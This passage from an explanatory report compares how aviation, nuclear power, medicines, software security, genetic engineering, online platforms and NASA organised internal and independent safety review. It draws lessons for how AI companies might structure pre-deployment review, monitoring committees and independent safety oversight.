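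Behind all this is the fact that one company's accident can harm its whole industry. According to the oil spill commission, the reaction to one utility's accident at Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Peer pressure still needed a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO's president then wrote to the company's leaders condemning their management of the plant, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards. INPO kept its evaluations apart from the industry's lobbying. In offshore oil, by contrast, the trade association both wrote technical standards and lobbied, and it spent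 years opposing a rule that would have made every company show it had a complete safety management system. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reports that the United States adopted the rule only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and almost two decades after Britain.

The available measures show improvement. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and less than one a year by 2000. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island. But automatic shutdowns mostly measure reliability, and a plant can run smoothly while a rarely used safety system deteriorates. Other changes may also explain some of the improvement, since the NRC tightened its rules after 1979, utilities retrained their operators, and everyone gained experience. INPO's leaders told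 the oil spill commission that self-regulation had transformed the industry, but they had an interest in saying so. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a frequent critic of the industry, reviewed 14 special inspections that the NRC launched in 2010 and found that many of the events happened because owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated known problems.

The United States Navy went further in separating powers over its nuclear submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. The last of these was the *Thresher*, which sank in a test dive with 129 people aboard. Within 54 days the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. A third office checks compliance. No submarine certified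 under SUBSAFE has sunk. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified. This record supports organisational reform about as well as any in these industries, though submarine losses were rare enough that chance and better engineering may have played some part.

The NRC's balance between safety and speed is still changing. A 2024 law required it to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, and a May 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. These measures changed how fast the regulator has to work but did not remove the need for a licence.

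### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured syrup. Its laboratory had checked the mixture's taste, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

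The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But the FDA's power to stop a sale was weak, because an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide.

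Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the American market, but about 20,000 American patients still took it. The company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. All the harm came before any sale, at a stage the 1938 law barely regulated.

Congress closed both gaps in October 1962. A company now had to show that a drug was both safe and effective, and the FDA had to actively approve it. The law also covered experiments on people. Before the first human trial, a company must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and wait 30 days. If the FDA has concerns, it can order a clinical hold, which prevents a trial from starting or stops one already under way.

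Human trials then expose more people as the evidence grows. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to between 20 and 80 people to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 on several hundred to several thousand. Under American law, the FDA must clear the first human trial and approve the drug for sale. Between those points, the company normally decides whether to continue, while the FDA monitors the trials and can put them on hold.

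Every trial also needs approval from an ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board. In 1966, the US government began requiring this review for research it funded. It strengthened the rules in 1974, after the press revealed that officials had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades in order to study them. A board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. The institution's managers can't overrule a board's rejection, although many boards are now commercial firms that charge the sponsors whose trials they review.

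In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the company knows who is getting the drug, so nobody running the trial can see whether the drug is killing people. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, checks for this. At set intervals an independent statistician sends the committee the results for each group, and the committee recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the committee tested for a difference five times, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance would be about 14%. The committee therefore agrees beforehand to require much stronger evidence at the early checks.

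Outside monitoring of large trials spread after a 1967 report to the US National Heart Institute recommended it. Its value was clear in a trial of drugs that doctors were already prescribing widely for irregular heartbeats, believing they prevented sudden death. In 1989 the monitoring board stopped the part of the trial that tested two of these drugs. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. The doctors treating the patients could not see this pattern. A monitoring board can usually only advise, but a company that ignores its advice to stop has to explain this to the FDA and the ethics board.

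Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Drug companies therefore have units that collect reports of harm after a drug goes on sale. European law requires each company to name a qualified person who is responsible for this work and always available. The FDA has a surveillance office separate from the office that approves drugs.

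That separation came under strain in 2004, when Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told the Senate that the reviewers who had approved a drug also controlled what the agency did about it later, so they had a reason to defend their first decision. A 2007 law gave the FDA power to demand new studies and label changes after approval. People still disagree about how much evidence to require before sale and how much afterwards, especially for drugs that treat fatal diseases. The FDA still requires permission before the first human trial, as it has since 1963.

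Medicines have no measure as clean as accidents per flight. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Karen Lasser and colleagues, 2002) found that companies had withdrawn 16 of the 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, or 2.9%. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) counted three withdrawals among 222 approved from 2001 to 2010, or 1.4%. Drugs may have become safer, or the FDA may have come to prefer warnings, because 32% of the later group needed a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or a safety alert. Better chemistry and laboratory tests for toxicity have also changed which drugs reach a trial.

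### The settled forms compared

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Industry demand, then collisions and crashes | Distrust of the AEC, then Three Mile Island | Mass poisoning in 1937, then thalidomide |
| Early gate | Approval of the design | Permit to build | Permission for the first human trial |
| Review inside the company | Delegated engineers and a safety management system | Quality assurance staff independent of schedule | Units that track harm after sale |
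| Outside check | FAA | NRC and INPO | FDA, ethics boards and monitoring committees |
| What still shifts | Who signs certificates | Speed of licensing | Evidence needed before and after sale |

All three industries combined embedded and separate review. Each kept people inside the company who knew the work and gave someone outside it control of the requirements. This resembles the combined arrangement in the invented example of 100 hazards, in which embedded reviewers pass on what they find to people with more power. The histories also fit the prediction that companies stop moving the safety function once an outside body sets the requirements. But three industries are a small sample, and people study them because they turned out well. Leveson and colleagues found the same mistake of choosing cases by their outcome in research on high reliability organisations.

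### Whether the comparison holds for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most concern weapons and treaties. A smaller group, on domestic safety regulation, looks at nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance, and Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic. That is partly because the review included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and someone who thought the comparison useless would have been unlikely to write one.

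The first difference with AI is that reviewers have no fixed set of uses to approve. The FAA certifies an airliner for stated weights, speeds and conditions, and the FDA approves a drug for a stated disease. A general-purpose model may write software and also answer medical questions, and its developer can't list all its uses, so a reviewer has no obvious point at which to stop testing. Medicine offers a partial answer. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other conditions once it is on sale, and since regulators can't approve every use beforehand, they rely on reports of harm. An AI company could likewise test the most dangerous uses before release and monitor the rest, provided it can still withdraw the model.

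The pace of AI development is a harder problem. Certifying a new aircraft typically takes three to five years, according to the FAA. A company that releases a model every six months would release eight in four years, and a requirement written for the first might not cover the main hazard of the eighth. The older sectors have rules for handling change. For example, an American company with delegated engineers must tell the FAA about any reorganisation that could affect their work, and the engineers can't continue the affected checks until the FAA approves the change. AI companies could adopt a similar rule more easily than they could adopt aviation's timetable. A new review could start whenever a model gained a listed capability or access to a new kind of system, even if the last review had only just ended.

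AI also lacks an agreed measure of harm, which may be its most serious difference from these industries. The FAA could compare the weeks when it checked aircraft with the weeks when Boeing did, because both used the same standard for a properly built aircraft. Two AI evaluators may not even agree on what counts as a failure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats clinical trials and aviation as models because compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports make their information more trustworthy than private incentives would. In the paper's simulation of the AI market, keeping test questions secret brought most scores closer to users' satisfaction but made a few less accurate. Because the companies and customers were simulated, this result is only a hypothesis about real ones, but it suggests that keeping tests secret won't by itself produce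 an agreed measure of harm.

Incentives differ too. Fiebig points out that airline passengers are both the customers and the people who die in a crash, and that a regulator can stop an unsafe airline from landing. He was writing about computer security, where the people harmed are often not the customers and a service can operate from abroad. The same is true of AI. For example, a company that buys an AI model to screen job applicants won't suffer if the model treats them unfairly.

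INPO would be hard to copy for a similar reason. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and describing how a model went wrong may reveal how it was trained. It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI company would stop the others from growing, as Three Mile Island did for companies that ran reactors. If it would not, AI companies would have less reason to press one another to be safe, and a regulator would have to do more of the enforcing.

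AI can do harm before anyone buys it, and this is where the comparison with medicines works best. Around 1960 thalidomide injured American babies before any company had permission to sell it in the United States, and Congress responded by requiring a safety review before a drug is first given to people. The equivalent for AI is a review before a company's own staff start using a model, since that is when the model first gets access to real code and systems. Anthropic's 24-hour restriction on internal use of Claude Mythos Preview was a small version of this. The case for early review is stronger for AI than for medicines, because a drug trial limits the danger to volunteers who have agreed to take part, while a model with network access could affect people who have never heard of it.

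Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and shows what is unlikely to work. For example, delegation in aviation shows that an AI company can't give its embedded reviewers the independence of an FAA engineer just by copying the job title. The engineer's authority comes from an agency that writes the requirements, protects the engineer and can take away the company's privileges. Without such an agency, the reviewers will still depend on the goodwill of the head of research.

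Monitoring committees are easier to adopt, because drug companies set them up by contract and an AI company could do the same. A few outsiders would see the safety results at fixed points during training, before the research team had summarised them, and would say whether to continue. The company would first have to decide what to count, since it has no obvious measure like deaths in a heart trial, and then agree in advance which results should stop the run.

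## How software security, genetic engineering and online platforms settled safety review

Aircraft, reactors and medicines need a government's permission before anyone can sell or operate them. Operating systems, gene splicing and social networks developed without such licences, as AI has, and the people who built them set up safety review themselves. Some of those arrangements have held up much better than others.

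### Software security

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms infected hundreds of thousands of computers through flaws in Microsoft's software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told all staff to put security ahead of new features. His reason was largely commercial. He wrote that people would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work, according to Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002). *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reported that the Windows division then stopped writing new code for its next server system for all of February. Developers took security training and began reviewing existing code.

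The halt came late in development only because the product was already at that stage. Microsoft then spread the same work over the whole life of a product, and in 2004 it made the resulting process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), compulsory. The SDL applied to any software that handled personal data, ran in an organisation or connected to the internet, which eWEEK reported was about 90% of the company's products.

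*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes six stages. The table shows an invented flaw at each stage: a program opens pictures sent over the internet, and a malformed picture lets an attacker take over the computer.

| Stage | Security work | What could happen to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The team gets a security adviser and plans its security work | The adviser notices that the program will open files from strangers |
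| Design | The team lists what attackers might want and how they could get in (threat modelling) | The team marks the picture-reading code as a way in |
| Implementation | Developers scan and review code and feed the program malformed input (fuzzing) | A test picture crashes the program and a developer fixes the code |
| Verification | The team searches old and new code again during public testing | Someone finds the same mistake in code from an earlier version |
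| Release | The central security team carries out a final review | A reviewer reopens a crash report that the team had dismissed as harmless |
| Support | Staff investigate flaws that outsiders report | Engineers teach the scanning tool to catch similar mistakes |

Each adviser, whom Microsoft staff called the "security buddy", came from the central team and stayed with a product from the first plans until release. Advisers reviewed plans, told managers when security work was falling behind and helped the product team solve its own problems. They so knew much of what an embedded reviewer would know about the product, but they did not report to the person in charge of shipping it.

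The final review took place two to six months before the software was finished. The product team answered a questionnaire, a reviewer interviewed them, and for major products specialists tried to break in. Reviewers gave top managers a picture of how well the software would stand up to attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. If they found many flaws of one kind, the team was supposed to go back to the stage that should have caught them. A review like this depends on managers who will act on it. It changed how Windows Server 2003 was configured when it shipped.

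Microsoft's evidence that the SDL worked was mostly counts of flaws found after release. Lipner and Howard reported fewer serious security bulletins in the first year of Windows Server 2003 than in the first year of Windows 2000, and only one bulletin in two years for the newer system's web server. Microsoft later counted 66 vulnerabilities in the first year of Windows Vista, against 119 for Windows XP.

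The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look, and outsiders may have spent less time on a new product with fewer users. Microsoft also counted the flaws and rated their severity itself, and it had to rate those in Windows 2000 retrospectively. Two other comparisons, for its database and email servers, used equal periods before and after an update, so researchers may already have reported the flaws that were easier to find by the time the second period began. Lipner and Howard called it premature to make conclusive claims. The drop for Vista is large enough that the programme as a whole probably helped, but the counts don't show how much the advisers contributed compared with the training, the tools or the final review.

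The central team thought that threat modelling at the design stage mattered most. It considered late break-in attempts a much less useful way to find flaws, and took a productive attempt as a sign that earlier work had failed.

Faster releases then led developers to do more of the checking themselves. Lipner (2010) reported that the SDL by then required software to find flaws, to record whether a team had met the rules and to help the advisers. Companies across the industry began running automatic security checks each time a developer submitted code, so the developer could learn of a mistake within minutes. Many also trained one member of each team as a "security champion".

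In 2014 Microsoft moved the central group into its cloud engineering division. Scott Charney, who ran the group, explained in *Looking Forward* (2014) that a process built for boxed products on a three-year cycle no longer fitted. He wrote that he had designed the change himself and that it did not reflect a loss of commitment. The group kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL after the move.

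Nine years later, hackers linked to China got into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had drifted from the priorities Gates set in 2002. Microsoft responded by putting a deputy security chief in each engineering division, under the company's chief information security officer, and tying part of senior executives' pay to security. Keeping the SDL compulsory had not been enough to keep security a priority, though the breach can't simply be blamed on the 2014 move, because much else changed in those nine years.

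### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, might pick up a dangerous gene and spread. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

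*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Because nobody could estimate the risk well, precautions would start strict and change with experience. A few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, had to wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976, which it said were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the two scales used to grade each permitted experiment with *E. coli*. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary careful laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility. Biological containment ran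 from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of the bacterium, to EK3. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the DNA carrier so that no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required tests in animals.

A scientist who wanted to insert random fragments of bird DNA, for example, needed P3 and EK2. If the scientist first purified a single fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes, either grade could drop by one step. Random fragments of adult primate DNA needed P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No EK3 bacteria existed yet, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do the work.

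This put the approval step before the organism existed, just as an American reactor needs a permit before anyone builds it. Reviewers could test the bacterium and inspect the laboratory, but they had to judge the new organism from the parts that would go into it, much as a reviewer of a planned AI model has to judge it from earlier models.

Under the first guidelines, the scientist estimated the hazard, a committee at the university certified the laboratory, and the NIH panel that judged the grant application checked the estimate. Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists preferred this central control because they did not want local committees to second-guess their experiments. They soon found that NIH had to approve every change to a project under way, and the delays annoyed them. The guidelines also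 had no procedure for revision, so they hardly changed for two and a half years. Fredrickson adds that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic.

A revision of the NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979. It exempted many experiments, set out how to make further changes and began to return responsibility to the universities. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists what followed. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain, which about 80% of studies used. Many scientists now had to notify only their local committee, by this time called an institutional biosafety committee. In July 1981 NIH exempted work with that strain from the guidelines. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar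 organisers, and a colleague had proposed that spring to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

NIH relaxed its rules one step at a time while nothing went wrong, which resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, but with two important differences. The shuttle engineers raised their limit after seeing damage, whereas NIH had deliberately set strict rules when it knew little about the risks, and relaxed them after the experiments had produced no known harm. NIH also had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and from the end of 1978 the committee included more people from outside biology, so outsiders had a chance to object to each step.

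The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of this research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. This is reassuring about the technology, but it can't show that the committees prevented anything, because the danger may have been small from the start.

Congress considered a dozen bills on genetic engineering in the late 1970s and passed none. NIH instead enforced its guidelines through its grants, which it could take away from a university that broke the rules. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency that paid for most of the research should not also regulate it. The same conflict had led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission, but NIH was never split this way.

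Others have criticised the committees themselves. A committee's members mostly work for the university whose research they approve. In the mid-2000s Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, asked universities for their committees' minutes and assessed 218 committees from the responses. He concluded that they were ill prepared to review research that terrorists or armies could misuse, according to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). The committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. That is a partial defence at best, because a committee that misunderstands its rules can't review research properly.

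Caruso, Myatt and Bierer (2020), in *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, complain that a project at several universities usually needs a review at each one, which takes extra time without evidence that it makes anyone safer. They describe an agreement that lets one committee decide for all the universities. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) finds that biosafety staff often join policymaking too late and lack the authority to act decisively.

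NIH is now reworking the system. Since June 2025, committees have had to publish their minutes. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards and took comments until 19 October. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a scientist working with a new agent with no established risk rating would need approval from both NIH and the local committee. The committee alone would review most other work. A single member could approve low-risk experiments, although NIH (2026) notes that the current rules forbid single-member approval. Each committee would need at least five members, including two from outside the institution, and nobody could review their own project.

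The draft also treats incidents differently depending on what NIH wants to learn from them. Laboratories would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours, and institutions would publish all incident reports. They could also report near misses confidentially to a separate data centre, and NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless someone had been infected or an organism had escaped into the environment.

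### Online platforms

Social networks and online marketplaces call their safety function "trust and safety". Its staff deal with harm that users do to one another, such as fraud, threats and images of child abuse. Over the past 25 years, companies have put these teams in nearly every part of the business.

At eBay, which helped popularise the term "trust and safety", the work grew out of operations, because buyers would not send money to strangers unless somebody dealt with fraud. At Google in the 2000s, lawyers decided many of the hardest YouTube cases, which often depended on what a national law or court required. Facebook later split the job between a policy group that wrote the rules, operations staff and contractors who applied them, and engineers in an "integrity" group who built software to detect violations. The policy group was part of a department that also lobbied governments,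 and former employees complained that this gave politicians too much influence over content decisions.

The choice of department also affects when safety review happens. If a company adds live video, its operations team usually learns about abuse from users' reports after the launch. Before the launch, lawyers and policy staff can say what the rules forbid, and engineers in the product team can add a delay or limit who may broadcast. But those engineers work for an executive who wants more people to use the feature.

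Facebook dissolved its separate civic integrity team, which worked to protect elections, soon after the November 2020 US election. The company said it was spreading the work across other teams. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked thousands of internal documents, said the decision convinced her that Facebook was not willing to invest what safety required. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams in 2026 set off much the same argument.

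Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and within weeks had laid off about half the staff, including most of its AI ethics team. According to figures that Australia's online safety regulator later obtained from the company, trust and safety staff worldwide fell from 4,062 to 2,849, or by 30%, between the purchase and the end of May 2023. The cut was deeper among trust and safety engineers, the people best placed to change a product before launch, whose number fell from 279 to 55, or by 80%. The figures don't show how much more harm users suffered.

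Meta and TikTok also reorganised their safety work in 2025. In January Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and said it would move its American trust and safety teams from California to Texas. In May the broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews its staff carried out before it changed a product. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex problems. TikTok put hundreds of trust and safety jobs at risk in London and Berlin while it expanded automated moderation. Software can check far more posts than people can, so having fewer staff does not necessarily weaken protection, but the quality of an automated questionnaire review depends on the product team's answers.

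Law has started to limit these choices. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, regulates both when companies review risks and whom the reviewers report to. A company must assess risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It needs a compliance function independent of its operations, whose head reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. Outside auditors check the company each year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. According to the documents NPR reported on, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to oversee decisions about products in the EU.

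The European Commission imposed the first fine under the act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and poor access to data. In January 2026 it opened an investigation that bears more directly on early review. Users had used Grok, the AI model built into X, to make sexualised images of real people, including some who appeared to be children. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before launching them.

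### What made the arrangements last

Customer demand quickly got Microsoft working on security. The people harmed by worms were the ones buying Windows, and some of them could buy something else. This demand weakens when customers stop noticing the danger, which fits Woods's account of safety teams losing influence as memories of a failure fade. It is even weaker on a social network, where advertisers pay but users suffer the harm. Many advertisers left X after Musk took over, but he owned the company and could accept the loss.

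Of the methods these three sectors used, funding conditions have the longest record. For 50 years, NIH has required safety review of genetic engineering as a condition of funding. It has changed nearly everything about that review, including which experiments need approval and who gives it. The conditions work because American universities can't easily replace NIH's money, but a private laboratory without NIH funds can ignore them. The leading AI companies don't depend on any single funder in this way. A government that buys a great deal of AI could require review in its contracts, though a company with enough other customers could refuse.

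The Digital Services Act requires a company to keep an independent office, but it can't guarantee that the office has enough engineers or that managers listen to it. The Act has also been in force for only three years. Even so, X's new owner was able to dismantle much of the company's safety function in weeks partly because few laws at the time required a platform to have one.

A shared professional identity seems to improve safety review more than it protects it from cuts. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety profession's association, represents safety officers and committee members from universities, companies and government laboratories, so the new head of a biosafety office can learn from people who have done the job elsewhere. Trust and safety staff founded their own association in 2020. Two years later, it could offer its members at Twitter advice and contacts, but it had no power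 to stop the company from cutting their teams.

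## What accident investigations found about safety teams

NASA is the most useful case among the organisations that accident investigators have examined, because it reorganised its safety staff several times in 40 years and investigators later recorded each change.

### NASA's safety offices before 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and broken through the front edge of the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. It went back to 1958 to explain why NASA's safety staff had so little influence.

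In the early 1960s NASA had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, funded by the human spaceflight programme whose work it checked. By 1963 the office no longer appeared on the organisation charts. For the next few years contractors and project offices handled safety themselves.

In January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress then set up an outside advisory panel and told NASA to create separate safety offices at headquarters and at its spaceflight centres. These offices had a clear identity, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw.

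After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office, independent of the programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July, but its head could only set policy and give advice. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1990 that safety offices at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA had still not introduced central funding when Columbia was lost.

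In 1996 NASA began to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over direct oversight of production and safety, and NASA monitored its work through reviews and statistics. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspections and lost many of its safety experts. That November, the advisory panel created after the Apollo fire concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that NASA was using past success to justify taking more risk and that its safety staff were not independent enough.

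In 2002 a task force proposed that every launch should need approval from NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body, so the safety body could stop any launch. Columbia launched six months later without approval from such a body. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations.

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, told Congress that NASA's safety measures "ebb and flow". In his testimony, published in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), he described how NASA tightened its management after each tragedy and then loosened it under budget and schedule pressure. Some of that pressure came from Congress and the White House. Woods's theory predicts this cycle, but the testimony isn't an independent test of the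 theory, because the Board had consulted Woods, Leveson and Vaughan before writing its report.

### The safety staff during Columbia's last flight

By 2003 the shuttle programme manager had a safety staff of one and bought further help from the field centres. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. The chief advised the programme manager and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, which required an independent opinion of the chief's own work.

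Launch film showed foam hitting Columbia's wing. A team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. Their computer model was meant for debris 400 times smaller than the foam, and the people running it were working for the first time without guidance from more experienced colleagues in California. The engineers' first briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission spent only three minutes on the subject.

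The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff were largely silent, although they sat in the engineers' team, in the room that evaluated problems and on the top management team. They had too little power or knowledge to challenge the programme, because they depended on it for money and could not do detailed analysis of their own. They could either accept the engineers' work or argue with people who knew more. Worried e-mails from other engineers also never reached the top team. Columbia therefore combined the failures expected of embedded and separate review.

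An independent safety team might not have saved the crew. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that earlier outside panels, including the one that investigated Challenger, had also missed the danger of falling foam. The Board proposed that people with no stake in cost or schedule review every exception to the shuttle's specifications, so that they would come across such hazards in their ordinary work.

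The Board also tried to avoid relying on hindsight. Gehman said it would have been "a cheap shot" to criticise NASA only for the foam, so the members looked for other dangers that NASA had decided to accept, and found about half a dozen. This makes the criticism more convincing, though nobody knows which of those dangers would have caused an accident.

The evidence on production pressure is mixed. Gehman said that every senior manager denied any schedule pressure, while the people working on the shuttle all described it as enormous. He said the Board did not claim that the pressure caused the accident.

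### Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation

The Board compared NASA with three organisations that had good safety records.

| Organisation | Where the reviewers work | Their power |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | In the office responsible for the Navy's reactors | They own the requirements and set limits for the fleet |
| SUBSAFE | In offices outside the submarine programme | They own the requirements and must agree to exceptions |
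| Aerospace Corporation | In a separate non-profit company | They advise, and the Air Force decides |

Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion plants from research to disposal, sets the limits within which the fleet runs its ships. Its director serves for at least eight years. Its leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must criticise it themselves. By 2003 the nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

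Naval Reactors does not leave safety to a separate safety department. Its director, Admiral Frank Bowman, told Congress that he was also its chief safety officer and heard about problems as they happened, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, splits these powers between offices. A programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs consent from both the technical authority and the office that checks compliance. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) identifies the technical authority as the Navy's ship design and engineering office, which Sullivan headed. After losing the *Thresher*, the Navy restricted how deep each submarine could go until it was recertified. An AI company could likewise limit a model's access to company systems until reviewers finish their work.

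SUBSAFE's record depends partly on whether one counts the *Scorpion*, which was uncertified, as covered by the programme. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, counts it as covered. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Whichever way one counts the *Scorpion*, SUBSAFE could protect only the submarines on which the Navy did that work.

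The Aerospace Corporation checks rockets for the US Air Force. *Statement of Mr. Ray F. Johnson* (2003) describes a review that begins while the Air Force is still deciding what it needs. The company's engineers work alongside the Air Force but have their own managers. They build their own computer models, review thousands of parts and test reports, and follow the rocket from the factory to the launch site. Before launch, the company tells the Air Force in a letter whether the rocket is ready, and an Air Force commander makes the final decision. This process requires someone to show that the rocket is fit to fly, whereas Columbia's engineers had to show that the shuttle was not safe.

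The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded from these examples that an independent technical authority should decide on safety requirements. The examples support this only in part, because the Aerospace Corporation has no power to decide, and the head of Naval Reactors is responsible for both the reactors and their safety. A clearer similarity is that all three have their own expert staff and are involved from early in the work. The Board also chose these examples because they had succeeded, which is a weakness of the high reliability research too.

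The Board recommended that NASA create a Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the shuttle's technical standards, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power mattered because NASA entered a foam strike in its main problem database only if somebody had declared it an anomaly, so the database did not show how often foam came off. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

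### Did outside checking cut launch failures from 14.6% to 2.9%?

The Board reported that 2.9% of launches failed when the Aerospace Corporation was involved, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. If outside checking caused that difference, it prevented about four in five of the failures that would otherwise have happened. But the figures came from a 2002 briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the Board did not say which years or how many launches they covered.

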